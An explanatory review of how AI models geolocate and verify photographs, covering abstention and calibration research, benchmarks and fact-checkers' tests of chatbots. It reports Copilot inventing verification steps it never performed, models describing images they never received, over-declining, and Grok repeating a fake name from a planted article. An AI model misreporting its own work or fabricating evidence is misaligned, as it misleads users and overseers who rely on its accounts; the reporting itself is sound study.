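The model should decline to answer if its confidence is below 32% when the penalty is 2,500 points, or below 49% when the penalty is 5,000 points. At 20% confidence, it should decline in both cases.

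The rule is simpler when answers are only right or wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the confidence threshold for answering is c / (1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. The best penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess in a game does little harm, but a journalist who intends to publish the location may prefer no answer to one with a 20% chance of being false.

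A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90% when the true figure is 30% will still answer when the penalty is c = 1. Its estimate implies an average gain of 0.8 points per question, but it actually loses an average of 0.4.

### Abstentions in GeoGuesser Bench

Across the 23 models Mao and colleagues tested, 46% of the championship rounds and 39% of the tasks at other places scored zero. About half of these zeros came from models that used up their steps without answering, and most of the rest came from models that declined to answer. The table shows results for some of the models on all 122 coordinate tasks, without web search.

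| Model | Declined | Ran out of steps | Average when it answered, championship | Average when it answered, other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,588 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94 | 0 | 4,401 | 4,324 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86 | 0 | 4,231 | 4,419 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 6 | 4,457 | 4,347 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 97 | 4,987 | 4,999 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 4,019 | 4,221 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 4 | 4,570 | 4,666 |

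GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 declined most of the tasks but averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points out of 5,000 on the rest, compared with 4,221 for GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. The first two models may have declined mainly the places they couldn't locate. However, each average covers a different set of places, and a model can get a high average without good judgement about when to decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect on the tasks it answered, but it answered only a few because it ran out of steps on nearly all the others. Qwen3.5-122B declined more often than any other model in the table and was the least accurate when it did answer.

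GPT-5.2 probably declined too often. Even if GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 5,000 at each of the 23 places that GPT-5.2 answered, it must have averaged at least 3,900 at the 57 where GPT-5.2 declined, which is the score for an error of about 370 km. The two models had the same tools, so the evidence at these places was enough for at least GPT-5.4 to find a rough location.

### Two explanations for Kimi K2.5's improvement

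When Mao and colleagues gave the models web search, Kimi K2.5 declined 4 of the 122 tasks instead of 47. Its score rose from 2,016 to 3,999 on the championship rounds and from 2,717 to 3,979 at the other places. Search may have supplied evidence the model lacked. It may also have led the model to answer when declining was justified, because receiving search results may make a model more likely to answer, whatever the pages contain.

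The scores give a rough idea of how good the additional answers were. Without search, Kimi K2.5 averaged 4,457 points on the 19 championship rounds where it scored. If it did equally well on those rounds with search, the other 23 must have averaged about 3,600. The same calculation for the other places gives about 3,400. These averages are far above the 130 points of a random guess, so the model could give useful answers for many of the places it had declined. They are also well below its averages on the tasks it answered without search, so declining was partly justified.

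Whether the additional answers made the model more truthful depends on what it claimed. Answering Paris for a scene in Lyon earns 3,850 points in GeoGuessr, which is a good result and slightly more than the additional championship answers averaged. But if the model states the city as a fact, it has replaced an honest "I do not know" with a false statement.

Another test by Mao and colleagues suggests that things other than search could also make Kimi K2.5 answer more often. With no search but a limit of 80 steps instead of 40, it scored 3,038 on the championship rounds. Even if all its earlier answers had become perfect, it must have answered at least seven more rounds than before to reach that score. Only one round had previously run out of steps, so at least six of the additional rounds were ones it had declined. The extra steps may have let it collect more views, or its willingness to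 answer may vary from run to run.

Removing a tool can have the opposite effect. When Mao and colleagues removed the tool for moving between panoramas, most models scored higher, but two that tended to decline (Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5-397B, judging by the scores) scored lower and declined more often. This fits the first explanation, since a model with fewer views has less evidence and more reason for doubt. These models may also become more willing to answer after doing more work, regardless of what they find.

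A direct test would be to replace the search results with pages about unrelated places. If Kimi K2.5 still answered nearly every question, the act of searching would explain why it declines less often with search. If it went back to declining, the cause would be the content of the pages.

### Confidence after a search and after a calculation

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how tools affect calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model without vision, answered factual questions with and without search, and mathematics problems with and without the interpreter. They also tested a version trained with reinforcement learning to use each tool.

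They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions. This keeps the questions the same, so a change in confidence can't come from a change in difficulty. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, prompted to use tool | Confidence when wrong, trained to use tool | Right answers, no tool | Right answers, trained to use tool |
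|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.8 | 15.5 | 43.1 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 18.7 | 27.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 15.7 | 19.8 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 63.4 | 77.0 |

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, search and training together almost tripled the share of right answers. They also raised the model's confidence in its remaining errors from 88% to 95%. The code interpreter lowered the model's confidence in its errors on all three mathematics tests.

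Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the tools fail. A faulty program usually produces an error message, which signals a problem to the model. A search engine almost always returns pages, relevant or not, and the model may treat having searched as "due diligence". Pages that repeat words from the query can also look like support for the answer. SpotAgent's parade search, in which the model took pages about animal floats as confirmation of its guess, fits this description.

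The experiment leaves some doubt about this explanation because the two tools were tested on different kinds of question, and factual questions and mathematics problems may affect confidence differently even with the same tool. The model was badly overconfident throughout. Even with the code interpreter, its average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 87%. Xuan and colleagues did not test a larger model in this comparison, and they used no images.

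A geocoder doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its output is exact, like that of a calculator, but Xuan and colleagues group queries to outside databases with web search. That seems right for geolocation, because a geocoder's output rarely shows that the model has named the wrong place. Like a search, it would probably make the model more confident in a wrong answer. A zoom tool could act like either kind, since an enlarged sign may contradict the model's first reading or be just as blurred as before. None of these studies measured a model's confidence before and after it used either tool on a photograph.

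Sometimes a model's stated confidence hardly reflects the evidence. *SMARTCAL* (2024) found that the language models it tested tended to give a fixed figure, such as 80%, whenever they used search. Those models are now old, but anyone who asks an agent how sure it is should still check that the figure changes with the quality of the pages it found.

### Charging for confident errors

Developers can change the reward so that confidence matters. Xuan and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer and tried several rewards. In the one they recommend,

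a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²),

a wrong answer earns −β₂q²,

where β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the adjustment. With both set to 1, a right answer earns 2 points at full confidence and 1 point at zero confidence. A wrong answer loses 1 point at full confidence and nothing at zero confidence. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance does best with q = 0.3.

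This reward doesn't encourage the model to decline. A wrong answer given with zero confidence isn't penalized, so the model should always answer and report its actual confidence. Users could then apply whatever confidence threshold suits their purpose.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer, then subtracts (1 − q)² if the answer is right or q² if it is wrong, where q is the model's confidence. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers therefore receive the same reward. The 3-billion-parameter model became well calibrated on Natural Questions, but partly by getting more answers wrong, as its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

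With the recommended reward, the model's accuracy on the same test rose slightly, to 45.5%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 53 percentage points to 30, which is still large. On factual questions not used in training, the gap fell from 61 points to 19. Some of this improvement came from the model generally stating lower confidence, but it also became somewhat better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

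Another approach uses the probabilities a model computes for each word instead of what it states. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested, without tools, whether these probabilities reveal objects that a model has invented in a description. Given one invented and one real object, choosing by word probability identified the invented one 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance. Choosing whichever object came later in the description did better, at 80%, because models invent more as a description goes on. Several more elaborate methods relied heavily on this position effect, so they could easily miss an invention in the first sentence.

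### Answers about images that aren't there

The clearest reason to decline is that the model has received no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave 200 questions about pictures, without the pictures, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model described the missing pictures without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included licence plates, expiry dates and locations.

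Four of the models also kept 70% to 80% of their scores on six standard tests when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. But luck doesn't explain all of the results, since GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of the questions on a microscopy test without seeing the images, and random choice among five options would give 20%.

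OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much the instructions matter. OpenAI removed the charts from a set of chart questions and counted how often the model tried to answer anyway. It also gave the model questions that required web browsing, with a browser that always returned an error, and counted deceptive responses, meaning those that misrepresented what the model had thought or done.

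| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browser that returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following a strict format instruction, such as "Only output an integer", over declining to answer. SpotAgent's instruction to give valid coordinates creates the same conflict.

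GPT-5.2 answered most of the questions about charts it had never received, but in GeoGuesser Bench it declined 77% of the coordinate tasks, even though it could see the street. The settings may have differed, but this contrast makes it unlikely that a model has one general level of caution. Mao and colleagues allowed the answer "I do not know", while OpenAI's strict instructions did not. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead estimates deception on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

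The low figures for the broken browser fit Xuan and colleagues' explanation, since the model gets an error message when the browser fails but no message when a chart is missing. The tests differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But Asadi and colleagues found something similar. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, and they infer that it had switched to answering more cautiously.

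Asadi and colleagues warn that an agent's software may drop an image between steps and that the model may continue as if it still had the image. For example, if a zoom tool returned an empty crop, the model could guess the name on a shop sign and then search the web for that name. Developers can reduce this risk by having the tool report an error whenever it has no image to return.

### Teaching models to decline

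In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) add a separate check before the answer reaches the user. They tested 14 vision-language models on about 19,000 examples, some with an unrelated or blank image, and found that the models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. Their detector uses another neural network to measure how well the question matches each part of the picture, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the rate to 7.5%, but the detector sorted only 83.5% of the examples correctly into related, unrelated and blank, so it may withhold some good answers.

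*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains the model itself and offers a mathematical reason why ordinary training doesn't solve the problem. A model that ignores the image can come within

I(A ; V | Q)

of the best possible training loss, where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. This quantity is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most training questions about bakeries have the answer "bread", a model loses little by never looking at the picture.

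After the study trained the model by contrasting the correct image for a question with incorrect ones, the model no longer answered questions about blank images, but it also began to decline some questions with valid images. Its remaining failures came mostly from images of the right kind that weren't the ones the question was about. An agent that zooms in on the wrong shopfront faces this harder case, because the crop does show a shop.

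## Chatbots asked to verify real photographs

People who ask a chatbot about a news photograph often want to know when and where it was taken, who took it and whether it is genuine. Investigators and fact-checking desks have tested chatbots' answers and documented errors that spread online. Their tests are small and usually don't include the same chatbot without its tools. Fact-checkers also tend to write about errors that many people have already seen, so published cases aren't a random sample. This evidence shows that mistakes occur and how they develop, but not how common they are or whether search made them more or less likely.

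### Ten news photographs and 280 queries

In summer 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven AI systems on ten pictures by agency photojournalists. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports the results. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Each had to judge whether a photograph was real and give its location, date and source.

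An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. Of the answers to 280 queries, 14 (5%) met this standard. GPT-5 succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If each system received 40 queries, GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six systems together produced about three. The systems did better on location than on dates or photographers.

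The photographs should have been easy to trace, because news organisations had published all of them. A reverse image search compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of indexed web images and can find a copy that credits the photographer. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for that description. GPT-5 sometimes appeared to run a reverse image search, which may explain part of its lead.

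One description can fit many photographs. The Deep Research mode of o4-mini-high, which runs a longer series of searches, received a photograph of a house in Morocco damaged by the 2023 earthquake and mistook it for one of a shelled kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine. Both photographs show a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

In another case, Grok's Deep Research mode misidentified the location of a photograph of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, after correctly reading "Venice Beach" on one person's shirt. It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, then chose Italy because the number plate and the buildings looked European. A zoom tool could only have made the misleading words clearer.

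The Tow Center also ran some chatbots with and without their longer research modes, which is the closest this test comes to comparing tools. With these modes on, the chatbots declined to answer less often, as Kimi K2.5 did with search in GeoGuesser Bench. They also expressed less doubt, but they weren't necessarily right more often.

Every system labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabelled six. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, partly because "a thorough reverse search" had not found it at any news agency. A failed search is weak evidence of a fake if the search rarely finds real photographs. Suppose one picture in ten is fake, and the search finds 20% of the real ones and none of the fakes. A failed search then raises the probability that a picture is fake from 10% to about 12%, which is 0.1 / (0.1 +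 0.9 × 0.8).

Copilot invented all of its checks. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it reported extracting metadata from the file, running three reverse image searches and consulting copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file was a screenshot and contained no such metadata.

### Photographs that nobody had published

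Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, tests how well AI systems infer locations from photographs that have never been online, so a reverse image search can't find copies of them. In June 2025 it ran 500 tests with 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and o4-mini-high did best. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round two months later with 24 systems. This round used only 20 of the photographs because the other five had appeared in the first article.

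Each answer was scored from 0 to 10, with 10 for a specific and correct place, such as a neighbourhood or trail, and 0 for no attempt, so a wrong guess could apparently score higher than a refusal. Google AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" modes.

One photograph shows a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many older models identified the wheel and answered Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose own Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro placed the scene on a beach in France. Only Google AI Mode named Noordwijk. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research overall, so the search product built around a model may matter a good deal. But the two products may differ in their version of Gemini as well as their tools.

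In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models were approaching superhuman ability to locate outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho responded in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026) with a harder Bellingcat test of 52 unpublished photographs. They tested models from Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot AI, along with GeoCLIP and the commercial location service GeoSeer. Each system had to give a single pair of coordinates.

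Postma and Ramalho scored the answers with the system from the game GeoGuessr, which hardly distinguishes between small errors. By the formula in GeoGuesser Bench, an error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983. The difference between those distances would matter a great deal to an investigator who needs to identify a building. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which reducing an error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

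Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km of the correct location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best, but no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. Almost all the misses were wrong coordinates, because the systems rarely failed to answer. GeoSeer's fast version refused four photographs, Mistral Large 4 refused one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly timed out on another. Bellingcat is also developing tools for AI agents, and its preliminary tests suggest that they improve the results further.

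Fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) ran a smaller test a month later, described in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). They collected ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and removed the location data. They gave the same instructions once to each of six systems: the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao; DeepSeek with web search on; GeoSeer; and the open-source tool Geo-Sleuth, which combines a language model with reverse image search, satellite pictures and street views.

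ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth's was 0.63 km. Each placed seven of the ten photographs within 25 km of the correct location. Gemini and DeepSeek placed five each, with median errors of 259 and 420 km. But GeoSeer and Doubao earned the most points in total, because their results were more even across the ten photographs. ChatGPT's median doesn't reflect its worst answers. The test used ten photographs and one run, so repeating it could easily change the ranking.

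The fact-checkers had also ranked the photographs by how difficult they seemed to locate. They considered a street scene beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, because it includes a landmark and a legible bus stop sign. It ranked only seventh of ten in total points, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six systems placed a photograph from Spain within 1 km, although the fact-checkers had ranked it in the middle for difficulty.

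The paper warns that once a system has picked a wrong candidate, searching can easily turn up material that supports it. For a photograph of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a pier and found a 2023 government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and boathouses at Porvenir Bay. It cited the decree as evidence that the bay had the kind of infrastructure in the picture. Many other harbours have a pier and a promenade, so the decree may prove little about where the photograph was taken.

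### Photographs mistaken for older ones

According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok became a popular way to verify posts after X made it free to use within conversations in March 2025. Its replies are public, so fact-checkers can track its errors across answers.

On July 26, 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl in a crowd trying to get food in Gaza City. When users asked Grok about the picture, it replied that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, looked for a picture that might explain this answer. Reuters photographers took pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014. One, by Rodi Said, shows a girl of similar age with similar features, and the caption of another, by Youssef Boudlal, describes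 a Yazidi girl fleeing violence in Sinjar, but neither picture matches Hana's.

Grok named Said as the photographer in one reply and cited "Reuters and multiple fact-checks" in another. It gave the date as August 11 in a reply that Dirga quotes, and as August 10 in one that DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes. If Grok had found this picture on a dated page, it would probably have given the same date both times. A resemblance to the older photographs is therefore a plausible cause, though nobody outside xAI can see how Grok reached its answer.

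This mistake is hard to catch because anyone who checks whether Said photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014 will find that he did. To test Grok's claim, they would have to look for Hana's picture among Said's. DW ran a reverse image search, which led to the Associated Press and a set of 11 photographs from the same day.

On July 28, after users objected, Grok gave the right photographer, date and place. The next day it again told users that the girl was Yazidi. Technology ethicist Louis de Diesbach explains in *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) that correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't change what it learned in training.

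They describe a similar error with an AFP photograph of a starving nine-year-old girl, taken in Gaza City on August 2, 2025. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a child in Yemen in 2018. When challenged, it replied that it based its answers on "verified sources". Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, also placed the photograph in Yemen. Both chatbots could have learned to associate pictures of starving children with Yemen, so their agreement does not confirm the location.

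In June 2025, ChatGPT misidentified two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted the photographs after the San Francisco Chronicle published them that day. When a user asked about them, ChatGPT replied that they showed troops at Kabul airport in 2021. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, quotes the reply, which included the title of a set of photographs, the date in the metadata and the name of a US military archive.

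The archive exists, so others could check ChatGPT's answer. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) reports a search for pictures labelled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and published on the date ChatGPT gave. The search returned 78 images, none of them Newsom's. Reverse image searches found no copies older than the Chronicle's. ChatGPT's specific details made the claim easy to refute, but many people who saw the screenshot repeated the claim without checking it.

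Grok also linked the photographs to Afghanistan. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* reports that when a user pointed Grok to the Chronicle, Grok replied that it had checked the newspaper's claims and that the photographs were probably from the US Capitol in 2021. Both locations were wrong, and the Chronicle was the correct source.

### When the source itself is wrong

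In the Gaza case, the sources Grok seems to have drawn on were accurate but concerned other photographs. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok drew on a false source. It repeatedly told users that Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander who had wrestled a gun from one of the attackers, was "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who doesn't exist.

Information Age traced the false name to a site called The Daily, which was registered on the day of the shooting. Most of the site's links were dead, and its only other accessible article appeared to be a sham. Grok named the hero correctly at first, but changed its answer after a user gave it the contents of the fake article. In that exchange, the false page came from a person rather than a search. Grok later gave the false name to other users, including one who had asked about writing a children's book.

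A false page can make a chatbot's mistake look well supported because it supplies details the chatbot can repeat, such as an age, a job and quotations. It may also be one of the few pages available in the first hours after an event. People then post the name on social media, and the chatbot's own replies add to those posts. Grok can search X as well as the web, so a later search could return the article, ten posts based on it and several of Grok's earlier answers. These would look like a dozen separate sources, although they all derive from one article. No one has shown that Grok's search returned its own replies in this case.

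Grok also misidentified pictures of the event. AFP found that it described a verified clip of the struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. Citing other media, Grok also identified al Ahmed in a photograph as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas.

Chatbots may benefit more from better sources than from more searching. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models judged claims poorly, even with web search. Carefully chosen evidence helped them more than web search did. The study used written claims, so its results may not carry over to photographs.

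### Asking before and after a fact-check

A trial by the British charity Full Fact gives some idea of how a new web page changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing each fact-check and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One entry can cover several models, and Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so these figures don't give an error rate.

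About ten of the errors concern real footage that a model assigned to the wrong place, date or event. Many of the others concern AI-generated pictures or written claims. Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT answered that the video matched footage from an Israeli broadcaster in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini may have relied on the same page, since they gave the same date, but Full Fact doesn't identify one.

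After publication, all the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair aircraft window changed their answers. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about an AI-generated picture of Earth, while two other Gemini models repeated the error. A reliable page can therefore help a model correct its answer, but doesn't always. Some answers might also have changed on a second attempt even if no new page had appeared.

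OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the models through a developer interface, which differs from the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that when it retested the same claims, its website consistently debunked them. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos.

The last objection matters most for visual claims, because a model that couldn't open a link may have answered without seeing the image. Asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, ChatGPT described a car boot sale and a Gemini model described the back of a bus. These answers resemble the invented descriptions that Asadi and colleagues collected by withholding images. The chatbots' answers are still false, but they don't show that a model misread a picture.

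### Signs and buildings that led to the right place

As in the benchmark tests, chatbots do best when a picture contains something they can search for. One of the Tow Center's photographs shows police firing at protesters in Los Angeles in June 2025, with out-of-focus signs in the background. Most of the systems recognised the blurred text, which helped them find the exact location. Perplexity identified the Valencia flood from the number plate, the buildings and the muddy water, then searched for photographers who had covered it and found the right one. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity's Pro Search got completely right.

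*The Paper*'s fact-checkers observed DeepSeek search for the words on a shop sign, find a place with that name and follow the map link on the shop's page. Doubao compared the sign and the street with pictures of the shop, which is a better check when several shops share a name.

Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) shows the value and limits of this help. A video on X showed a crowd of women in niqabs walking past a brick wall, supposedly in London. A reverse image search led the fact-checkers to a TikTok video tagged with an Islamic boarding school in Temboro, on the Indonesian island of Java. They then found related clips that showed a sign and clearer views of buildings. They gave ChatGPT stills from these clips, told it the possible location and asked for coordinates.

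ChatGPT's coordinates for one of the related clips, filmed outside the gates of the school's dormitories, matched Google Street View. The fact-checkers had already given it the name of the school, so it only had to find the right spot nearby. Neither ChatGPT nor the other models they tried could locate the original video, which showed little more than a wall, some trees and blurred buildings. The fact-checkers compared satellite pictures of Temboro with the video's trees, the angle of the wall's entrance and a building with green lintels. They found a matching street on the east side of the school and confirmed it in Street View.
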